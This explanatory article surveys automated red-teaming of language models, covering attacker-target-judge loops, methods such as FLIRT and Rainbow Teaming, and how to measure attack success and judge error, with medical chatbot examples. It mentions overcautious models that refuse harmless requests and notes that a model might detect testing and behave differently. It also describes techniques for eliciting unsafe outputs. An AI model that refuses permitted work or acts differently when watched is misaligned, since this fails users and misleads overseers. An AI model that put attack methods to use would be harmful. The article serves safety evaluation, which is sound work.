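# Automated red-teaming of language models: learning adversarial prompts, explaining failures, and use in medicine

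## What automated red-teaming is and how a run works

Automated red-teaming means using one AI system to search for inputs that make another fail. Developers do it to find and fix failures before users encounter them. The name comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy against its own side.

The systems being tested are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation, piece by piece. The text a user sends is called the prompt. Most chatbots choose each piece of the answer partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it safety training, in which people or other models rate its answers and further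 training makes the preferred kind more likely, such as declining to help with a crime or telling a user to call a doctor. Safety training makes bad answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, and nobody can yet tell from inspecting a finished model which prompts will still produce one, so testers have to try prompts and see.

At first, people did the red-teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks that human testers had written against models of several sizes and kinds. Models that had gone through safety training with human feedback became harder to break as they grew, while the other kinds showed no trend with size. This is good for safety, but it means testers need more hours to find each new failure. Their dataset is also very small compared with the traffic of deployed models, which Jones, Tong and colleagues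 (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put at billions of queries a day.

Human testing is also hard to repeat. Two testers with the same brief will try different things, so a developer cannot find out whether this month's version is safer than last month's simply by repeating the test. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave human experts and an automated search the same budget of queries against GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The experts found 12 confirmed vulnerabilities and the search found 47. The team tested only one model and used its own search, so the ratio of roughly four to one may not hold in other comparisons.

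### One run, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its reference book sets a single dose of paracetamol for a child at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A tester starts with an ordinary question, called the *seed*, about how much a parent should give a boy who weighs 14 kilograms. The right answer is 210 milligrams.

An *attacker model* receives the seed and an instruction to vary it as a real parent might. It writes a version in which the parent converts the boy's weight to 31 pounds. This version is an *adversarial prompt*, a term for any input that someone writes or chooses to make a model fail, even if, as here, nothing in it is hostile. The tester's software sends it to the chatbot, the *target model*. The chatbot mistakes the 31 pounds for 31 kilograms and recommends 465 milligrams, more than twice the proper dose.

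Next, the *judge* decides whether the answer is a failure. Here the judge can be a simple rule that fails any dose above 15 milligrams per kilogram. In other runs the judge is a person or another language model, either of which can be wrong. The software then stores the prompt, the answer and the verdict together as one *attempt*. Because the target failed, this attempt is also a *failure case*.

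The attacker model then reads the record and writes another prompt based on it, which makes the process a loop. The new prompt might involve a different child and a different medicine but again give the weight in pounds. If the chatbot gets that wrong too, and a third like it, the tester has found a *failure mode*, a recurring pattern with a common cause. Here the cause is that the chatbot ignores units, which a developer can address.

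Real systems also keep records. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a testing system from Microsoft Research, divides each round into seven steps. It summarises past results, picks a category of risk and a testing strategy, fetches a related seed if it has one, and has the attacker model write both a prompt and a description of the safe answer. It then sends the prompt, collects a verdict, and saves everything before the next round. Besides deciding pass or fail, the judge rates how severe the failure is, how widely it could do damage, how easily it would recur and its own confidence in the verdict, and quotes its evidence. The system records which seed a prompt came from and what the attacker model changed, so a human reviewer can trace how the system reached any finding. A run stops when it reaches a set limit, which in these experiments was 1,000 or 3,200 rounds.

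### The 2022 experiment

Perez, Huang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind set this pattern in February 2022 with the experiment in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their motivation was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 16 hours, after users had provoked it into racist posts. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had missed this one. The team thought a machine might catch some of what people overlook.

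They used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), for two of the three roles. They gave it one set of instructions to act as the target, a general-purpose chatbot, and another to act as the attacker, which wrote questions to open a conversation. For the judge, they trained a smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive replies, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

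The attacker wrote its questions in four ways. In the simplest, the team gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, until they had half a million different questions. The judge marked the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

The other three methods built on those results. One gave the attacker five of the earlier questions as examples, strongly favoring those that had worked. A question whose reply the judge scored as certainly offensive was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply it scored as certainly harmless. Another trained the attacker further on the successful questions. The last used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply it drew. In its most aggressive setting, this raised the share of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The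 attacker had learned to repeatedly ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that question drew offensive replies.

Greater success came with less *diversity*, meaning that the failures differed less from one another in subject and in kind. A milder setting of the same training did about as well on both success and diversity as questions from paid human testers. Of the human testers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of those from the simplest method, so the machine was finding bad replies to innocent questions that people had been less inclined to ask. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, 37 never appeared in the human testers' conversations.

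Some offensive replies could be traced to the training text. The chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, which Perez and colleagues found 546 times in that text. They also found 1,709 replies that reproduced at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When the attacker asked for phone numbers in 100,000 different ways, 3,206 replies contained one, and the chatbot gave out a hospital's number as its own.

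Perez and colleagues presented the method as one tool among many, and their target was a chatbot that was weakly defended by today's standards. Practice has advanced considerably since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacker model of the same name succeeded against the much newer GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a test with hidden malicious instructions, compared with 13% for human testers.

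### Fixed tests, random generation and adaptive search

The simplest alternative to the loop is a fixed test set, where the tester runs the same list of prompts every time and counts the failures. This lets the tester compare two versions of a model on identical prompts. However, a fixed set will miss whatever its writers did not think of, and it can miss failures on prompts only slightly different from the ones they wrote. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot may pass a prompt about a child who weighs 14 kilograms but fail when the weight is given in pounds.

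Zhang and colleagues measured this gap on seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They sent stored prompts to each model unchanged, then used the same collection as seeds for an adaptive search, and scored both with the same judge. The search produced a higher failure rate in every model for which they had both figures. The difference was largest when the target could use tools such as email and files, which were simulated for safety. In that setting, the stored prompts caused almost no failures, while the search caused a substantial number in every model.

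In random generation, like the first method of 2022, the attacker model writes new prompts without looking at earlier results. The prompts aren't limited to a fixed list, but they still reflect what the attacker tends to write about. A model that seldom writes about pounds will seldom test pounds, however many questions it produces. Most attempts are also wasted. At a failure rate of 3.7%, about 96 of every 100 find nothing, and the proportion is higher for rarer failures. But because early successes don't influence later prompts, the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for that particular stream of questions.

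An adaptive search concentrates on areas where it has already found failures, so it can miss failures elsewhere. The 2022 attacker that kept asking about invisibility is the extreme case, but the tendency was still present in the tool-using tests of 2026, where one kind of attack, registering a malicious tool, took up the largest share of the budget and produced most of the failures. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues required each new prompt to differ from recent ones in features such as the speaker, language or format, and Wei and colleagues included minimum levels of diversity and category coverage in their definition of a good result.

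However, the adaptive search did not always find more risk than the stored prompts. When Zhang and colleagues broke down one set of results by ability, the search found no risk in how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro handled limits on its use of tools, while the stored prompts had found a little (an average of 0.264 on a scale that runs to 5). The two sets of tests differed in number and difficulty, so this one figure is weak evidence. It is still a reason to keep the stored prompts after adopting the search, and the two are easy to combine because old test cases make good starting points for the search.

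### Finding failures and estimating how often users meet them

The chatbot Gopher gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one set of test questions and 40% of another, as scored by the same judge. Neither set came from users. People often test models both to find as many distinct failures as possible, so they can repair them, and to estimate how often users will run into a failure. A good search for failures seeks out the prompts most likely to cause them, so its failure rate is not a reliable estimate of how often users will see one.

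In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept one target, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and ran the search 49 times, once for each pairing of seven models as attacker and judge. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%, and most of the variation came from the choice of attacker. They warn that such rates describe what a search finds, not how often failures occur in use.

The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test items on which at least one attempt succeeds. If a single attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, 392 attempts bring this to 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one attack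 method the best of 392 answers per item and its rival a single answer, then concluded that the first method was more effective. They also sent unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of the items. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts with one try each, using a somewhat different judge.

Red-teaming is still useful for finding faults. Chouldechova and colleagues note that it often serves as an "existence proof", and one overdose for a child who weighs 31 pounds proves that the pharmacy's chatbot has a fault, whatever the percentage. To learn how many parents will encounter the fault, the pharmacy needs to know how many give weights in pounds.

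Estimating frequency therefore requires prompts like those users really send. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to get them, which is to take recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write that reply instead. The share of bad replies is then a forecast for the new model. The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by half or more, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

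For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method also cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, which is why OpenAI treats it as an addition to red-teaming.

Rare failures matter because models answer so many questions. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000, but that failure will occur around ten times in a million questions from users. Jones and colleagues partly solved this problem. They estimated the probability *p* that each test prompt brings out the bad behaviour, even when every answer so far has been fine, and converted the ten highest values to scores using −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous prompts, this score rises almost linearly with the logarithm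 of the number of prompts, so one can extend the line to far more prompts than have been tested. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst prompt's probability among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The calculation assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so running it on prompts chosen by an adaptive search will not give a figure for ordinary users.

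## Deciding what counts as a failure and judging the answers

An automated search keeps the prompts that the judge marks as successful and writes more like them. If the judge marks the wrong prompts, the search will collect many that don't cause the failures the developer is looking for, and still report a high success rate. So the developer has to define what counts as a failure, and check that the judge can detect it, before the search starts.

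In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that a search can score well without finding the failures it was meant to find. They trained attacker models to make GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, state falsehoods, and ran the experiment with three different judges. One judge had learned from human labels, one from ChatGPT's labels, and one from an existing collection of true and false statements. They marked 74%, 76% and 95% of the answers as false, respectively. When the team read the answers, they found that the search with human labels had produced some political misinformation, often in garbled sentences. The other two had produced violent text and strings that looked like computer code, with no apparent tendency towards dishonesty.

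### Building the definition from the target's own answers

Casper and colleagues think testers usually start too late, with a judge that somebody else has built. Such a judge detects only the failures its makers had in mind. If it detects those well, the developer can use it to filter the model's answers, which leaves little for a search to add. They therefore divide the work into three steps, *explore*, *establish* and *exploit*, and build the judge in the second.

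Exploring means collecting a broad sample of what the target model produces. The team asked GPT-3 for interesting facts and gathered 80,000 sentences. They then grouped the sentences by similarity and took 20,000 from across the groups, so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones.

In the second step, people read the sample and work out which labels fit it. "True" and "false" were not enough, because GPT-3 produced many statements that an ordinary person couldn't judge either way. The team decided to look only for obvious falsehoods, and paid two people to label each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. This standard differs from truth, so the labellers marked a statement that camels store water in their humps as true because most people believe it. A developer of a school encyclopedia would need a different rule. ChatGPT, given the same three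 labels, matched the human label on only 54% of the statements. The team then trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to imitate the labels.

In the exploiting step, which searches for adversarial prompts, the attacker model earned a reward when the classifiers marked an answer as false, plus a bonus for prompts that differed from one another. With the human labels, the share of answers marked false rose from 30% in the first sample to 74%. In a companion experiment on the older model GPT-2, the share of toxic text rose from under 1% to 31%. Without the bonus for variety, the attacker in that experiment wrote little except the words "would" and "you" and drew no toxic text.

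The 74% is still a poor estimate of how often GPT-3 said something false, because the classifiers identified only 44% of the statements that people had called false in a set held back for checking. Casper and colleagues reply that a judge used for searching only needs to point the attacker in a useful direction. That seems right, but a judge used to report a rate has to be more accurate.

### Who is asking, and what a refusal costs

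Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers every question about children's doses with advice to ask a pharmacist. It will never recommend an overdose, so a judge that checks only for overdoses will give it a perfect score. But a parent with a feverish child at midnight may guess the dose, and the reply is useless to a user who is a pharmacist. The pharmacy therefore has to decide who its users are and count needless refusals as failures too.

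Research on attacks often skips deciding what counts as a failure and treats refusal as safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering its ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly respect it in two, and be borderline in seven. A model that helpfully answers such prompts gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them. They also point out that a definition of a bad answer can be precise but unrelated to safety, such as "contains the word 'hibiscus'".

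In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues distinguish *dissentive* risks, which people define differently (such as hate speech), from *consentive* risks, which nearly everyone recognises (such as leaking private information). Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They worry that this emphasis encourages exaggerated caution, and cite models that refused to help someone buy a can of Coke. A medical chatbot faces both kinds of risk. Recommending twice the proper dose for a child is a consentive risk, while expressing the wrong amount of uncertainty is a dissentive one, because doctors can reasonably differ over how much an answer should express.

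### Criteria that a judge can check

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, judges answers against small, separate criteria. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with professionals. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The work took 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper method.

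Each criterion describes something an answer might do and carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides only whether the answer does it. The score is then

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available,

with anything below zero counted as zero. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and obedience to the user's instructions. Context matters in both directions here: in the part of the test about emergencies, sending a healthy person to hospital is a mistake, as is failing to send a sick one.

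Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an example using their own company's medical assistant. A clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. One criterion gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first two sentences, and another deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Recommending fluids earns 7 points, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. The assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. On these four criteria it gets −3 out of a possible 25 points, so its score is zero.

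An answer that gave the fluids and the dose first, but didn't tell the clinician to call for help until its fifth sentence, would get 15 out of 25, or 60%. Points for other criteria can make up for a dangerous delay because HealthBench sets no minimum that every answer must reach. This scoring is reasonable for comparing models, but a red team looking for dangerous delays should have its judge check the criterion about calling for help separately.

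There is some dispute about the quality of such criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted their criteria without giving a rationale or formally linking them to medical evidence. The best counter-evidence concerns a later test, HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model and some manual checking to compare these with clinical guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 criteria that dealt with clinical matters and contradicted 28. Most of the content therefore looks sound, but this doesn't answer the complaint about the weights.

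The wording of grading criteria also affects scores. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) took criteria in HealthBench Professional that award full points for "at least one of the following", split each into separate items that shared the points, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 percentage points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. Over the whole test, scores changed by a few points, and the ranking of six models stayed the same. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians who wrote the criteria may have meant exactly what they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show which version is right. It does suggest that the ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores.

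### Rules, classifiers, models and experts

A rule can judge answers with almost no computation, and it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But it works only where a program can find the relevant information in the text. The pharmacy's rule fails any dose above 15 milligrams per kilogram. It will pass a dose too small to work, and a crude version will fail an answer that mentions 465 milligrams only to warn against it.

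A trained classifier needs a batch of human labels at the start but little further work. It tends to misjudge text unlike its training examples, which is what attacks produce. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one that classified answers as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four open models had given under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, and the people agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or about 22%. The researchers then tested four well-known trained judges, which did only slightly better than guessing on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

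This test was harder than the ones judges usually face, because the people labelled only flagged answers, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The same judges would score better over a whole run. But a red team reports the flagged answers, so the result casts doubt on any success rate published without reading a sample of them.

A tester who uses a general-purpose language model as the judge can write the criteria in plain language and change them quickly. Each verdict costs more than a classifier's and far less than a doctor's. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it was right on 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. A model judge did much worse in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers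 a live product whose chat agents handled transactions. It recognised about a fifth of the defect patterns that people found, and in one batch it flagged nothing while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Experts are the most expensive judges, and they disagree. In HealthBench's own check of its grading, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), so most disagreements had no third physician to break the tie. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the same data to test Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, as a judge. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.698 against the physicians' verdicts, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The model therefore agreed with a typical physician about as well as another physician would on these broad criteria. This is encouraging, but agreement at this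 level leaves plenty of room for both the model and the physicians to be wrong.

*MeditronFO* also compared Gemma with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the general ones, so no single adjustment would make their scores match. A developer who changes judges during a project has to regrade the old answers.

The different kinds of judge work well together. Experts can write the criteria and check a sample of verdicts, a model can grade the thousands of attempts, and rules can judge anything numerical.

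### Training a judge on its own mistakes

One way to improve a judge is to red-team it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this for reward models, the judges that developers use to score each answer when training other models. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It makes a mistake whenever it scores a bad answer above a good one.

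REFORM uses the reward model's own scores to find such mistakes. To produce a good answer with a low score, it starts with a language model trained to give good answers. At each step, that model proposes its most likely next words, and REFORM chooses among them using both their likelihood and the reward model's score, favouring low scores. The finished answer should still be good because every word was proposed by a model trained to give good answers. To produce a bad answer with a high score, REFORM uses a model trained on reversed preferences and favours high scores. It keeps the pairs of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly, adds them to the training data with the correct label, and retrains the reward model.

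Pathmanathan and Huang did this for only 5% of the training pairs. The new reward models held up better on average when someone padded an answer, repeated phrases or misspelled harmful words. On ordinary pairs, their accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Guessing would get 50%, so both the old and new models were weak judges. The method also depends on the "good" answers being good, which the team checked with two other language models instead of people. REFORM finds mistakes without explaining them, so a developer still has to work out what they have in common.

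### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

A developer who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the overall rate without correcting each verdict. Two numbers describe the judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The flagged answers are then a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

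observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that statisticians use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the pharmacy tests 1,000 answers and its judge, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, flags 340 of them. The observed failure rate is 34%, but the true rate is (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. The judge flags 180 of the 200 real failures and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 acceptable answers, which gives the total of 340. About 47% of the flagged answers are therefore false alarms, although the judge classifies 82% of all answers correctly.

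Researchers have to label a sample of answers by hand to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how large the sample should be. In one case, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and they needed about 200 labelled examples to get a margin of error spanning less than 10 percentage points in total. They also compared the corrected judge estimates with estimates from the human labels alone. On one set of comparisons between chatbots, human labels alone gave the steadier estimate for all seven judges they tried, but on an easier set, a small model with the correction did better.

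The formula can give a negative rate. If the pharmacy's judge flagged only 15% of answers, the corrected rate would be about −7%, because a judge with 80% specificity should flag 20% even when nothing is wrong. The usual remedy is to report zero. In the transaction product, the judge had flagged nothing, so the correction could not recover any of the 23 defects that people had found.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this happens when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 55%, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by ten points. The correction is therefore close to useless for judges as poor as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

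It also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the test answers as on the labelled sample. This is less likely to hold in an adaptive search, because an attacker model rewarded based on the judge's verdicts can learn to produce false alarms. The developer should therefore draw the labelled sample from the search's own results, and draw a new one when the attacker changes.

### When two success rates can be compared

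If a chatbot has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, it has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150 independent attempts (1 − 0.98^150). Two testers could therefore report 2% and 95% for the same chatbot if one measures failures per attempt and the other measures whether any of 150 attempts fails.

A judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. If a chatbot never fails and the judge has a specificity of 98%, the judge will still flag at least one harmless answer in 150 attempts about 95% of the time, assuming the false alarms are independent. This probably explains a strange result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. An attack that draws up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful had the highest success rate against a small Gemma model, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that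 were really harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Two chatbots with the same average failure rate can get different results when each question is asked many times. Suppose both fail on 20% of single attempts. If the first always fails on one question in five and never on the others, asking each question 49 times still produces failures on only 20% of questions. If the second has a 20% chance of failing on every question, asking 49 times produces at least one failure on almost all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 models when they increased the randomness of the answers. The failure rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one failure in 49 attempts rose because the risk had spread over more prompts. A previous study had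 concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable, but much of the effect came from how the study counted failures.

They set two conditions for a fair comparison. First, both rates must estimate the same thing. A success rate from one attempt can't be compared with one from the best of 49, just as a medical trial can't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Second, both rates must be accurate, which using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee. In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good answers, giving a measured failure rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, giving a rate of 60%. The first system looks much safer, but the judge's errors account for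 the entire 14-point difference. The remedy is to measure those errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues doubt that people should feel reassured when they hear that a company has red-teamed its model. They note that a 2023 order by the US president mentioned red-teaming eight times but didn't specify what to test for, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. Alongside their survey of papers, they examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on these questions. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They conclude that presenting such a loosely defined activity as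 the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater".

They had only public information, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed. They also concede that in all six cases red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This fits the view of Chouldechova and colleagues that a red team can prove a fault exists without measuring anything. But this supports red-teaming only when the red team finds something. The public mostly hears about red-teaming as a reason to believe that a model is safe, which depends on tests that find no harmful behaviour.

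Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies that one can calculate how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 independent prompts all come back clean is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. Clean results provide much less evidence about rare failures. Kaur asks how many clean prompts it takes to halve the odds of a given failure rate against a rate half as high. If the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts are too few, so larger tests of the same kind are no help against very rare catastrophes.

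These figures count only the failures the judge reports, so they are less reliable when the judge is poor. If the pharmacy's chatbot fails on 1% of questions and its judge catches nine failures in ten, the chance of 299 clean verdicts rises from 5% to about 7%. If the judge catches only one in five, like the one in the transaction product, the chance rises to 55%, and a clean run is almost no evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

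Kaur's argument also applies to adaptive searches. If a search breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A second search that breaks 90% of both kinds has the same success rate against unsafe models, but its failures provide no evidence of safety. To use a failed search as evidence of safety, a developer would need to try the search on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes roughly independent trials, which may not hold if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

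A red team can make a definite claim if it fixes its definition of failure, counts its attempts and knows its judge's error rates. An outsider can check the claim only if the company publishes this information, and Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for reporting it. They propose a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether someone else could reproduce the work, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

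## Choosing the next prompt from the results of earlier ones

An attacker model keeps no record of its earlier attempts. If one attempt shows that the pharmacy's chatbot mishandles pounds, the attacker can use that result only if the tester's software includes it in the next instructions. Language models tend to imitate the examples in their instructions, which researchers call *in-context learning*, so the software can change what the attacker writes by changing the examples. It can do this after every attempt, without any training, even when the tester can reach the attacker model only over the internet.

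These methods differ mainly in what they keep from earlier attempts. Early methods, from 2023 and 2024, kept a few successful prompts or a sorted collection of them. Later ones keep statistics on which strategies worked, train a small program to predict what will work, or rewrite the search program.

### Successful prompts as examples

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues at Amazon, 2023) gave a small attacker model an instruction and four prompts written by people, then asked it for a similar one. When classifiers marked the target model's output as unsafe, the new prompt could replace one of the four, so the attacker worked increasingly from its own successful prompts.

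The hard part is choosing which example to replace. If the software always drops the oldest, the human-written prompts are gone after four successes, and the search may drift away from the failures the testers had in mind. If it always replaces the newest, three human-written prompts stay for good, which keeps the search on its subject but limits what it can learn. The most effective method in most of their tests tries the new prompt in each of the four places, compares the resulting lists with the old one, and keeps the list with the highest score:

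score = λ₁ × effectiveness + λ₂ × diversity.

Effectiveness is the sum of the classifiers' scores for the outputs that the four prompts produced. Diversity is the sum of the differences in meaning between each pair of prompts. To measure these differences, the software turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The tester sets the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂.

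Suppose the pharmacy's list holds three questions that give a child's weight in pounds and a less effective one about mixing two medicines. If λ₂ is zero, the next strong question about pounds will replace the one about mixing medicines, leaving the attacker with only questions about pounds from then on. A larger λ₂ can keep the question about mixing medicines on the list.

Most of the team's experiments attacked image generators. When set to pursue only effectiveness, the scoring method got unsafe images from Stable Diffusion with 85.2% of its prompts over 1,000 rounds. The rate was 33.6% for the 2022 method of Perez and colleagues, which draws its examples from a fixed pool of earlier prompts. In the one experiment on a language model, a small open model called GPT-Neo, the scoring method succeeded with 50.9% of its prompts and the 2022 method with 9.9%. The fixed pool probably explains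 the gap, because if it holds few good prompts at the start, the attacker never sees better ones.

High success rates could come with a lot of repetition, though. When the team used a different attacker model, BLOOM, against a version of Stable Diffusion with added safeguards, 86.6% of the prompts succeeded but only 3.9% were unique, or about 39 different prompts in 1,000 attempts. Raising λ₂ increased the variety and lowered the success rate.

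Mehrabi and colleagues also tested the effect of classifier errors by flipping 20% of the classifiers' verdicts at random. The scoring method still succeeded with 77.6% of its prompts, more than the alternatives did. This is reassuring only about random errors, because if a classifier consistently misjudged one kind of answer, the list would fill with prompts that produce that kind of answer.

Amazon later adapted FLIRT to test its own Nova models, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). The company started with prompts chosen by human testers and fed the successful ones into the next round. It used the system to look for needless refusals as well as prohibited answers, and extended it to several languages and to multi-turn conversations.

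### An archive sorted by type of failure

A list of four examples has little room for variety. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a grid, with the kind of harm along one side and the style of the prompt along the other. With ten categories on each side, the grid has 100 cells, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

In each round, the software picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell, and the software discards the rewrite if it is too close to the original. Otherwise the target answers it, a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the software keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful one. The team preferred comparisons to scores because language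 models agree with people more often when comparing two answers, and because no later prompt can beat one that already has the maximum score.

The method relies on adapting prompts from one cell for use in another. A prompt that works on one subject will often work on a related one after small changes, so each successful prompt is a starting point for finding others.

The clearest evidence that reusing earlier questions helps comes from an experiment with trivia questions, where failures were wrong answers. The team sorted questions into a grid by topic, question word and length, and compared a small Llama 2 model's answers with those of a larger reference model. They ran one search that built on earlier questions and another that wrote every question from scratch. The search that reused questions filled 97% of the grid's cells, compared with 90% for the other, and its questions had an average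 effectiveness score of 0.91, compared with 0.79. Both searches used a grid, so the gain came from reusing questions. However, the reference model could also be wrong, so a correct answer might have counted as a failure.

A search that stores its prompts in a grid can still fill the grid with near-copies. Removing the check for similarity raised the share of stored prompts that succeeded from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap in wording between them from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 is the maximum. Without the check, the search found a few prompts that worked almost anywhere and spread them across the cells. The version with the check is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many different weaknesses a model has, even though a smaller share of its prompts succeed.

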